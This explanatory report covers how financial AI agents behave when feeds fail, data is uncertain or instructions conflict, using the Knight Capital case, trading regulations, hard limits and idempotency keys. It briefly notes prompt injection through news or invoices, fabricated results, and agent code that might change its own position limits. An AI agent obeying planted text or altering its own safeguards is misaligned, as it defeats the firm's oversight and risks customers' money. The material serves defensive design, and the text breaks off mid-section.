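# How AI agents in finance behave when systems degrade, information is uncertain or instructions conflict

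## What a financial AI agent does, and the three conditions that test it

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. In finance, agents draft credit assessments, sort compliance alerts, prepare payments and place trades. They depend on price feeds, account ledgers, payment networks and document stores. When these systems stall, return old data or fall out of sync, an agent often keeps running. How it behaves then matters to banks, brokers and their supervisors, because an agent with the right permissions can act on a mistake before anyone sees it.

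### The agent loop

On each pass through the loop the agent reads what is in front of it, decides on a next step, makes a tool call (one request to another system, such as a balance query or a payment order) and observes the result, which joins what it reads on the next pass. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write this cycle as a control system. At step t the world is in some state Sₜ, of which the agent receives only a partial observation, Oₜ. It then updates its memory M from the earlier memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning Z and the feedback E on its previous action:

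Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

The language model uses this to produce new reasoning, Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ), and then chooses an action based on that reasoning, Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ). The action changes the world, the agent receives feedback, and the cycle repeats.

As the notation shows, a bad observation goes into memory, and every later decision draws on that memory. A balance query that returns yesterday's figure at step 3 can therefore still distort a payment at step 9. The sign ~ means "drawn from a probability distribution", so two runs from the same starting point can produce different reasoning and actions.

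A conventional trading algorithm also runs in a loop, but programmers wrote its decision rules beforehand. Given the same inputs, it normally sends the same orders, and an engineer can read the code to see what happens when a price is missing. Arunkumar and colleagues describe older rule-based agents as robust in the situations their designers foresaw but brittle in others. Predictable code can still do great damage, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012. A language-model agent may cope with an error message it has never met, or look for a second data source when the first is down, but nobody has written down in advance what it will do. Many systems combine the two approaches, with developers fixing the permitted steps and the model making the local decisions.

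An agent differs from a chatbot in the tools it can use. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, that an agent's tool calls can change the state of the world. If a chatbot misstates a balance, the reader may catch the error, but an agent that makes the same error may transfer money based on it.

### Three conditions

Degraded operation means running while a tool, data source, model, memory or network works partly, slowly or not at all. For example, if a trading agent's price feed froze forty minutes ago but its order channel still works, the agent can trade as fast as ever on outdated prices.

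Goals or data can be uncertain even when every system is working. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American retail broker, contains a sample instruction to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The instruction doesn't specify whether to measure the fall from yesterday's close or today's high, or whether a share that drops 2%, recovers and drops again calls for one purchase or two. Data can be ambiguous too. When two news services report different earnings for the same company, both figures are usually correct.

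An instruction conflict occurs when an agent cannot obey all its instructions. For example, a client may order a portfolio agent to match an index exactly, while a compliance rule forbids it to buy one of the shares in that index. The agent lacks a rule for which instruction takes precedence, or the authority to make one. More information would not help, because both instructions are clear.

The three conditions can overlap. A frozen feed leaves the agent uncertain about the price, and that uncertainty can bring the instruction "trade today" into conflict with "never trade on old data". It is still useful to distinguish the conditions because their remedies differ. An engineer repairs the feed, the client explains the goal, and someone with authority settles the conflict. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for its agents, warns that they can misinterpret instructions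 and act on incomplete or outdated information.

### Stability and the kinds of failure

An agent is stable if it behaves similarly when it repeats a task and when small details change, such as the wording of a request, the order of the documents or the arrival time of a reply by two seconds. Average success is a poor guide to stability. Suppose the price feed freezes in ten of an agent's 1,000 trading sessions. If the agent mishandles those ten and handles the rest correctly, it scores 99% despite failing every time the feed froze.

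An average also doesn't show how failures are spread. Suppose two agents each complete 95% of their tasks. One fails only on documents in a foreign currency, so the firm can send those to a person and rely on the agent for the rest. The other has a one-in-twenty chance of failing on any task. If its failures are independent, it completes ten tasks without an error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and no one knows in advance which task to check. A plain average also counts a clumsy memo and a misdirected payment as one failure each. For such reasons, Hsu and colleagues want safety conditions that an agent must pass however good its other results are. They also observe that an agent's risks shift when its model, tools or credentials change, so a measurement of stability can go out of date even if no one decided to alter the agent. A stable agent can still be unsafe, for example if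 it pays twice every time a reply is lost.

How an agent handles a fault depends largely on whether it can detect it. A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error code or a refused permission, while a silent failure looks like success. For example, a query for a month's transactions returns only the first hundred rows, without a warning, and the agent reports that a supplier received nothing after the 12th. That report is a fabrication, a wrong or unsupported result that the agent states as fact. Loud failures can also lead to fabrication if the agent responds to the error by making up a plausible figure.

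Failures can also be transient or persistent. A transient failure clears by itself, so waiting and retrying often works. Retrying during a persistent failure only adds load or delay, because the failure lasts until somebody repairs the cause.

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | A data provider answers "service unavailable" for forty seconds | A broker has revoked the agent's credential and refuses every order |
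| **Silent** | A price feed repeats the same quote for an hour, then recovers | A document reader drops every page after the first |

A real fault can involve more than one of these conditions. When an order times out, the agent knows that the reply is missing but not whether the order went through. A second attempt may complete the payment or duplicate it.

How much harm these failures do depends on whether someone can undo the action. Anyone can delete a draft, but once a company releases a wire, it usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how hard they are to reverse. On that measure alone, they treat an unattended agent that can only read as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire for one-click approval. Reversibility also determines when a check must happen. A reviewer can correct a memo the next morning but must check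 a wire before it is released. Inaction can be hard to reverse too. A missed payroll date or an unanswered margin call (a broker's demand for more collateral) does harm that a later payment may not repair.

### A payment agent

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices and a feed of the company's bank balance, then sends payment orders through a software interface that the bank provides to its customers. It can send orders of up to $25,000 on its own, but a member of the finance staff must also approve anything larger.

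The agent's instructions come from a written payment policy and from requests the finance staff make during the day. Invoices are data, and suppliers have no authority over the agent, but an invoice can contain sentences that read as commands.

On a normal day, the agent receives an invoice for $18,400. It reads the amount, due date and supplier's account number, checks that the balance is sufficient, sends the payment order, receives the bank's confirmation and marks the invoice as paid. For a $31,000 invoice, it follows the same steps but waits for a person's approval before sending the order. Only software can stop a wrong payment below the approval threshold, while above it the company also relies on the approver's attention.

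Auditors have traditionally tested single controls, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. The payment agent could pass every such test and still go wrong if the balance changes after the query and before the order. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, who says that auditors of agents must test the whole sequence of actions, including paths nobody expected.

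### What banks and brokers allow in late 2026

Financial firms give agents far more freedom to draft than to move money. Most of the large deployment figures concern drafting and other internal work. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, the American custody bank, where 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform with more than 125 live AI uses. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and at the payments company Stripe, staff review and merge more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week. The firms supplied these figures themselves, and they cover users and output but not error rates. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating adoption claims cautiously because the industry has no clear definition of an agent.

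Some of this internal work comes close to payments, although validating a payment instruction is very different from releasing the funds. By mid-2025 BNY had one agent that validated payment instructions and another that wrote security patches and asked a manager to approve them, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.

Robinhood has gone furthest in letting agents trade for ordinary customers. In May 2026 it let technically minded users connect their own agents, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). That week the company began offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 per agentic account, so the figure may well include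 data requests as well as trades.

The agent trades from a dedicated account, within limits that the customer can set. Under the May arrangement, it could read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but place orders in only one. Roberts describes the approval step as opt-in, whereas Robinhood says approvals are on by default. This matters because many customers will never change the setting. Either way, Robinhood holds the customer responsible for what the agent does and warns that an agent's strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

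Between 13 and 20 October, by contrast, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab said they block outside agents from acting in customer accounts, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan and Citi still let customers share read-only data through approved connectors, and Schwab is developing a similar option. Wells Fargo chose to permit agents at the customer's risk, under terms that take effect on 24 November and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

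Banks have technical and commercial reasons for these blocks, so the blocks don't show how reliable agents are. One technical problem is that an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks to the bank exactly like the customer, with the same permissions and no separate record of what it did. The payment agent above uses a channel made for software, so it does not pose that problem in the same form. Banks also have a commercial reason, because agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay interest. The Paypers reports an estimate that paying 3% on such balances would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. There is little evidence of actual harm so far, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the October reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

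### Stop, carry on or hand over

An agent's permissions determine what it may do in normal operation. Its designers must separately choose its failure behaviour, meaning what it does when it can no longer work normally, and opinions differ on what that should be. Some think the agent should stop, with software outside its control blocking further actions and putting it in a safe state, a predefined condition in which it can remain without adding to the harm. Others think it should keep up the functions that still work reliably and retry what is safe to retry, because halting payments or trading also does damage. A third view is that it should hand over the task and its current state to a person, who then decides what to do.

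## The case for stopping: hard limits and halts outside the agent

People who want a degraded agent to stop argue that a faulty system cannot reliably judge its own fault. A trading agent that works from a frozen price feed calculates its losses from the frozen prices, so its figures look normal. A language model that has misread an account number may well repeat the error when asked to check. Supporters of stopping therefore want separate software to cap what the agent can do and stop it at the cap. This software does not have to diagnose the fault, because it counts orders, dollars or losses, and nothing the agent writes can change the count.

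Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give two further reasons that apply especially to language models. First, outsiders write much of what a trading agent reads, such as news and social-media posts, and planted text can override the rules in its instructions, so a limit that exists only in the prompt can't be relied on. Second, the agents can be slow. In their tests, TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-driven roles debate each trade, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. If such an agent had to reason before halting, its open orders could stay in the market for four minutes in the meantime.

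### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-known example involves conventional software, not AI. Knight Capital, a broker whose orders made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its order router. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

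Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had tracked the shares traded and stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could then keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

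The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a programme for retail orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for it, intending to delete Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, where the flag would still start Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the technician's work.

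At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders in rapid succession, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

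Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This worsened the problem, because flagged orders arriving at those servers now started Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, resulting in 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

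### Where a control would have cut the loss

The SEC found that Knight lacked every control in the table below.

| Point in the failure | Missing control | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, when Knight moved the counter | A retest of the old code | Engineers discover that Power Peg no longer stops |
| From 27 July, during installation | A second person checks every server | The old code never runs |
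| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | The error emails reach monitoring staff as alerts | Staff have up to 89 minutes to repair the server before trading starts |
| Just after 9:30 | Software compares orders leaving the router with orders entering it | The router halts once it has traded more than customers asked for |
| Just after 9:30 | A position limit blocks new orders | The unwanted position stops growing near the limit |
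| During the 45 minutes | A rule for when to disconnect a faulty system | Trading ends while engineers look for the cause |

Knight's unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any software that could block orders. The final positions totaled about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. If they grew at an even pace, a working limit would have started blocking orders within the first second.

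Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, and it sent no alerts. It also fell behind when volume was high, which made its figures inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new ones came from.

A cap on the size of each order would probably have done nothing, because the fault was visible only in the total and rate of trading. The 397 million shares were spread over 4 million trades, an ordinary average of about 100 shares per trade. Knight also had a price control, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price. It did not cover the 212 orders, and the SEC points out that it could not have stopped a wrong order at a price inside that band.

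Knight already knew how to build an automatic halt, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded a loss limit. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether other systems could trade on old data.

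Knight's experience supports an outside halt, particularly because the engineers' repair spread the fault. Ordinary care when installing software also matters, since a second person's review in July could have prevented the event. But a firm cannot rely on such checks alone for an AI agent, because no one can inspect in advance every action a language model might choose.

### What the rules require

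The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already applied to Knight. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls that block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Brokers must review their controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year.

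The rule also requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so that a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. An order that a customer's AI agent sends through such a broker therefore goes through checks that neither the agent nor the customer can switch off.

Having a rule did not guarantee a working control. In 2011, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5. But its staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

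The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, considers the kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected.

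Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. By the end of Knight's 45 minutes, 4 million trades had already gone through, and withdrawing the unfilled orders would have achieved little unless something also blocked new ones. The EU regulation therefore requires controls that act before an order leaves the firm, including price bands, caps on the value and volume of an order, and a limit on the number of messages. A firm must also count how often a strategy executes. After a set number of repeats, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This last control best fits what went wrong at Knight, where the same program kept repeating trades it had already completed.

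The regulation still requires people to watch the algorithm in real time, both the trader in charge and a separate risk function. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and they need another way to manage the orders and positions left behind, because a halt can itself cause harm.

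Under European Commission rules, a broker that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must put their orders through its own checks, and only the broker may set or change the limits. But a broker will set many of these limits to protect its own capital. A client's agent could lose an entire $5,000 account without coming near them, so the client needs tighter limits as well.

### Caps, disconnections and halts

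A company can put similar controls around the supplier-payment agent described earlier, which may send up to $25,000 per order without approval. On its own, this size cap is easy to get around, even by accident, because the agent could pay a $60,000 invoice in three instalments of $20,000. A daily cap of, say, $100,000 limits the combined amount. A rate cap, such as ten payments an hour, stops an agent that keeps repeating a payment because the bank's replies are not getting through. The company can also restrict payments to accounts on an approved list.

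Trading agents need a cap on losses too. Wang and Saxena recommend separate loss limits for each security, each sector and each day. The software should calculate losses from the broker's or exchange's prices. If it used the agent's own reading of the market, one frozen feed could disable both the agent and its safeguard. When the agent reaches a limit, Wang and Saxena recommend blocking further trades instead of selling the position, because automatic sales drove prices down further in their simulated market.

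If a trader's connection to an exchange fails, the trader can't withdraw offers to buy or sell that are already waiting there, and somebody may accept them after the market has moved. With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange or broker withdraws these offers automatically when the connection drops. If the price feed freezes while the order connection stays up, nothing triggers the cancellation. An agent can also hang while the software underneath keeps its connection alive, so a careful design also cancels the offers if the agent misses a regular check-in. With either type of cancellation, the trader still holds any shares already bought.

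For sudden market shocks, Wang and Saxena propose a halt that works without a model call. They would give the agent a slow path for reasoning and a fast path made of fixed rules. One possible trigger is a price move of more than three standard deviations within a minute, which would be more than 0.3% for a share whose one-minute moves usually have a standard deviation of 0.1%. The rules would then freeze new orders and cancel non-essential open ones. They would also require calmer conditions for restarting than for stopping, so that the agent doesn't switch on and off around a single threshold.

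The fast path reacts to measurements, and its designers have to choose the threshold that triggers it. A low threshold stops the agent during harmless price swings, while a high one lets more bad trades through. A frozen price never crosses a threshold for price movement, so the software also needs to check how old the data is.

All these controls need to be separate from the agent in practice. If the agent can use its login to edit the approved list or raise the daily total, it is no longer subject to a hard limit. The controls also need enough computing capacity to keep working under heavy load, as Knight's slow monitoring screen showed.

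### What published trading agents contain

Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University looked for such controls in academic designs for language-model trading agents. They selected 15 of 127 papers, each describing a distinct system with at least some autonomous decision-making. Two human experts used a written checklist to rate each design on nine measures, giving full, partial or no credit. Four measures covered robustness (foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering) and five covered security.

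Of the 60 robustness ratings, 39 were for no credit and none were for full credit. Twelve designs received no credit for quick reaction, and no paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Six designs received partial credit for containing losses, but their methods were loose. ContestTrade, for example, lowers the ranking of its worst-performing agents only after they have lost money.

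Wang and Saxena also checked the code of the seven designs that had an official release. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examine each release three times and cite the file and line behind every judgement. The three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. A separate program searched for code that places orders or enforces limits. None of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss (an automatic exit at a set loss), a position limit or a cap on total losses outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code contains neither.

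ContestTrade also runs Python code written by the model in the same process as the rest of the program. If a developer stored a position limit in that process, the model's code might be able to change it.

The audit covers research designs, so it provides little evidence about the systems that banks use. A low rating means that a paper did not describe a control, though a working version might still have it. None of the seven releases can place an order with a broker, so a limit would have had nothing to block, and a broker's own controls would apply if somebody connected a release to one. Claude had also seen the human ratings before it examined the code, which may have influenced its judgements. The results matter most to people who reuse the code. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and anyone who links it to a brokerage account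 will have to add the missing limits.

There is less evidence about banks. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals about the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added the two figures together in its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which overstates the result, and Wang and Saxena repeat the claim. The survey doesn't show how many banks lack a kill switch, because a bank could have one and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations, or have none and choose another area.

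A kill switch is of little use if no one knows who may press it. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that banks must decide this before an incident, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees a pattern. Knight's engineers had no clear guidance in 2012 on when to disconnect the router.

### Paying for the errors that remain

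Some losses occur even with well-designed limits, and somebody has to bear them. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two other organisations proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for settling such losses. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports their argument that better models make errors rarer but cannot eliminate them, and that a low probability of error does not protect a customer who has already lost money. They therefore want the parties to agree in advance on what happens financially when an agent fails.

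The arrangement depends on what the customer has at stake. If an agent writes a report, the customer mainly risks the fee, and an escrow account can hold the fee until someone has verified the work. Exchanging currency is riskier because the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. Lichtenberg gives the example of an agent that should convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. For such tasks, the agent's provider would have to post collateral. An underwriter could also assess the risk, charge a premium and repay the customer if the agent failed.

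Insurance would work best alongside hard limits, because with a cap the underwriter knows the most a single error can cost. Suppose an agent can pay no more than $25,000 at a time and sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong place. The expected loss is then at most $2.50 per payment. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, that maximum rises to $25. The researchers acknowledge that pricing this risk accurately is the main obstacle. Proving a claim could also be difficult, since a poor choice within an agent's instructions is harder to show than an unauthorised bet.

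Insurance also doesn't prevent the error. A company whose supplier goes unpaid may get its money back from an insurer and still lose the supplier.

### Wrong payments that look normal

The main weakness of hard limits is that they catch only errors that look unusual. Suppose a fraudster sends the payment agent an invoice for $18,400 that copies a regular supplier's layout but gives a different bank account. The amount is below the $25,000 threshold and well within the daily total, and a single payment doesn't trigger a rate cap. Unless the company also checks the account number, the payment goes through.

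Lowering the threshold to $10,000 would send this invoice to a person, along with many genuine ones. The company could keep lowering it until the agent paid almost nothing by itself, but any threshold high enough to let normal payments through would also let through errors of the same size.

Supporters of hard limits can reply that software should compare records as well as amounts. Each of Knight's small trades looked ordinary, but comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault. The European Commission requires trading firms to reconcile their own logs with records from trading venues and brokers. The payment company could compare the account number on the invoice with the one on file, which would stop the fraudster's invoice. It could also match the invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record, and reject a second payment for the same invoice.

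These comparisons only help if the agent cannot alter the records on both sides. If the agent also maintains the supplier file, a fraudster could send it a false notice of new bank details, then an invoice that matches them. Other errors leave no mismatch, so a fixed rule can't catch them without information that the records lack. For example, the agent might pay a genuine invoice in full although a manager had agreed a discount by telephone, or buy a permitted number of shares because of a false news report.

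Hard limits cap the total loss even when a fault goes unnoticed. If the agent can pay out at most $100,000 a day and nobody notices the fault for 20 working days, the company can lose at most $2 million. In practice the loss would usually be much smaller, because most payments would still be correct. To reduce the maximum loss, the company has to lower the daily limit or find the fault sooner.

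## The case for carrying on: recovery and reduced service

A hard limit caps what a faulty agent can lose, but people still depend on the work it was doing. If an agent that runs payroll halts on payday, employees go without wages and some miss their rent. A trading agent may be buying $5 million of shares and selling $5 million of index futures to offset the risk. If it halts between the purchase and the sale, its owner is left with an unintended bet on the market, and a 2% fall costs about $100,000. If an agent halts and leaves a margin call unanswered, the broker can sell the client's holdings, perhaps at the worst price of the day. If a bank's customers can reach their accounts only through an AI assistant, an outage locks them out of their money.

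Halting a financial agent is often less safe than it looks, because debts fall due and prices move while the agent is off. A full halt also stops work that a small fault doesn't affect. For example, a payment agent that loses its exchange-rate feed can still pay domestic invoices. If a company sends 5,000 payments a month and 2% of them time out, a rule that halts the agent at every timeout would halt it 100 times a month.

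### What resilience rules ask of a firm

Regulators make a similar argument in their rules on operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep important services going through a disruption. In the UK, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, requires a firm to identify its important business services and document the people, technology and information behind each one. The firm must also set an impact tolerance for each service, which FCA (2021) defines as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, measured in time and any other relevant way, beyond which clients or markets could suffer intolerable harm. The firm must be able to stay within that tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption.

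Suppose a payroll company sets a tolerance of six hours of disruption. Its agent halts at 9 a.m. and engineers need until 5 p.m. to repair it. The halt may have prevented wrong payments, but the company has missed its tolerance, and the FCA expects to be told. Because the rules protect the service rather than the agent, the company could have met its tolerance by having clerks upload the payroll file by hand.

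The FCA's guidance is that a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients or break another rule. A firm may resume a degraded service, but usually only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of keeping the service off until it is fully repaired. A payroll run based on corrupted salary data would probably fail that test. For banks and insurers, the PRA Rulebook's *Operational Resilience Requirements* also tie the tolerance to the firm's safety and soundness or, for systemically important firms, to the stability of the UK financial system.

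The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms to have a continuity policy that keeps critical or important functions going and to respond to incidents in a way that limits damage, according to the text in Advisera's *Article 11*. A supplementary regulation, in Advisera's *Article 26*, requires recovery plans to specify the conditions that activate and deactivate them. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which fault puts an agent into reduced service and what ends it. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, all but the smallest firms must test the systems behind these functions at least once a year. A firm remains fully responsible when it buys the technology from someone else, so a bank is still responsible for a missed payroll if the fault lies with the company that supplies its language model.

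Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, applies the idea to customers in its standard for AI financial products. If the AI fails, customers should still be able to use all core account functions through a channel that doesn't depend on it. They should also be told, by a separate route, which functions are affected and what they can use instead.

### Retrying and working around a fault

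Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by what the agent should do next. It should repeat the call after a temporary error such as a dropped connection, correct the call if the error message names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. Smaller models often get even the easy case, the temporary error, wrong. Five of the six open models they tested (7 to 35 billion parameters) repeated the call in at most 37% of such cases.

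Ordinary software can handle the retries instead. It usually waits longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Those six waits add up to 63 seconds, long enough to outlast a 40-second outage at a data provider. Adding a small random delay to each wait keeps thousands of clients from retrying at the same instant, and limiting the number of attempts keeps the software from retrying forever when a fault persists.

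Retries can overload a service that is already failing. A circuit breaker, which is software between the agent and the service, prevents this by counting failed calls and, after perhaps five in a minute, immediately rejecting new ones instead of sending them. After a pause, it lets one test call through and restores the connection if that call works. Each service should have its own breaker, so that failed balance queries don't also cut the agent off from the invoice store.

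A second data source helps only if it fails independently of the first. Two price vendors may both rely on the same exchange feed and freeze together. The backup may also run 15 minutes late, which is good enough for a monthly report but dangerous for trading. The software should therefore attach the source and age to every figure it passes to the agent.

If no backup exists, the agent can switch to read-only mode, in which it looks things up and prepares drafts but changes nothing. A payment agent whose bank interface is down could keep reading invoices and queue the payment orders. To enforce this mode, the software should withdraw the agent's permission to send payments. It must also recheck each queued order before release, since staff may have paid the invoice in the meantime.

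### When a payment times out

Retrying a balance query is harmless, but retrying a payment can be expensive. Suppose the company's agent sends 5,000 payments averaging $4,000, and 2% time out, leaving 100 with unknown outcomes. If the bank executed 60 of those and only its replies were lost, retrying all 100 without checking pays 60 invoices twice, at a cost of $240,000. Never retrying avoids the duplicates but leaves the other 40 invoices, worth $160,000, unpaid.

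An idempotency key solves this. The key is a unique label on a request that makes a repeated request take effect only once. Before sending an order, the company's software creates a key for the invoice and saves it. After a timeout, it resends the order with the same key. For 60 of the orders, the bank finds that it has already processed the key and returns the original confirmation. It executes the other 40 for the first time. All 100 suppliers receive exactly one payment, without the software having to check which orders had already gone through.

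If the bank doesn't accept keys, the agent can send a status query instead and resend the order only if the bank has no record of it. This also works for the 60 and the 40, provided the missing orders are lost. If ten of them are only delayed, the bank will have no record of them yet, so the agent will resend them and the bank will receive them twice once the originals arrive.

| Response to the 100 timeouts | If the 40 missing orders never arrive | If 10 of the 40 arrive late |
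|---|---|---|
| Retry without a key | 60 paid twice ($240,000) | 70 paid twice ($280,000) |
| Never retry | 40 unpaid ($160,000) | 30 unpaid ($120,000) |
| Query, then retry without a key | All paid once | 10 paid twice ($40,000) |
| Retry with the original key | All paid once | All paid once |

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking cannot entirely remove the late-arrival problem. Suppose an agent without keys always replaces a lost payment within a time T, and an executed payment takes a time λ to show up in a status query. If the original order executes more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent will pay twice, because it cannot tell a slow order from a lost one before it resends.

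The proof allows one exception, when the bank guarantees that every order either executes or expires within a known time Δ. In that case, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then query. In Li's simulation, this worked when delays were fixed at 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that allowed for an hour's delay completed the task exactly once in only 84% of cases and took 50 minutes on average. When software attached keys, agents did so in 94% of cases and took a minute and a half.

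### When the key does not help

The protection depends on the retry carrying the original key. If the agent invents a new key for each attempt, the bank sees two separate payments. It can do the same by accident. In Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, the software computes each key from the contents of the request:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket)

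The software reuses the key k for its own retries. But if the model issues the payment again and changes the memo from "Invoice 4471" to "Inv. 4471, second attempt", the formula gives a new key because the payload differs. A new attempt in the next time bucket also gets a new key. If the agent keeps the old key but changes the request, a service that follows the payment company Stripe's rules rejects the request, which prevents a duplicate but may leave the supplier unpaid.

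Keys also expire. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studies conventional payment software that saves its progress at checkpoints and, after a crash, repeats everything since the last one. The age H that a payment can reach before the software repeats it is:

H = c + p + d + r + δ(d + r) + Λ

Here c is the time between checkpoints, p the minimum pause between them, d the length of the outage, r the restart delay and Λ the longest delay in receiving a record. The factor δ accounts for the backlog, and δ = 1 means that catching up takes as long as the interruption. With δ = 1, a 13-hour outage gives an H of about 26 hours, which is too long for a provider that keeps keys for only 24 hours. Engineers can easily miss this problem because the numbers are spread over several files and the provider's documentation. In a live test with a simulated provider, Sharma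 killed the program after a charge and restarted it once the key had expired. The same order with the same key produced a second charge, which did not happen when the provider still had the key.

Sometimes the connection provides no way to send a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines ACP, a checkout protocol that requires a key over its ordinary web interface. The version for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, accepts a complete checkout request without one. In the formal model, a replay can then repeat the payment.

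These failures suggest that the model should not manage the keys. Fixed code can create one key per invoice, store it, and replace any key that the model supplies. It can also keep a record of debts and refuse to pay the same debt twice. *Mnemosyne* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit a second time, changing only the key it sends to the payment provider. The code rejects the request or sends it for review because the deposit is already committed.

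### Experiments on duplicate writes

Li's experiment, the largest on this problem, covers 25,930 runs in simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar tasks. Nine models carried out jobs while the simulator introduced faults, and a hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect.

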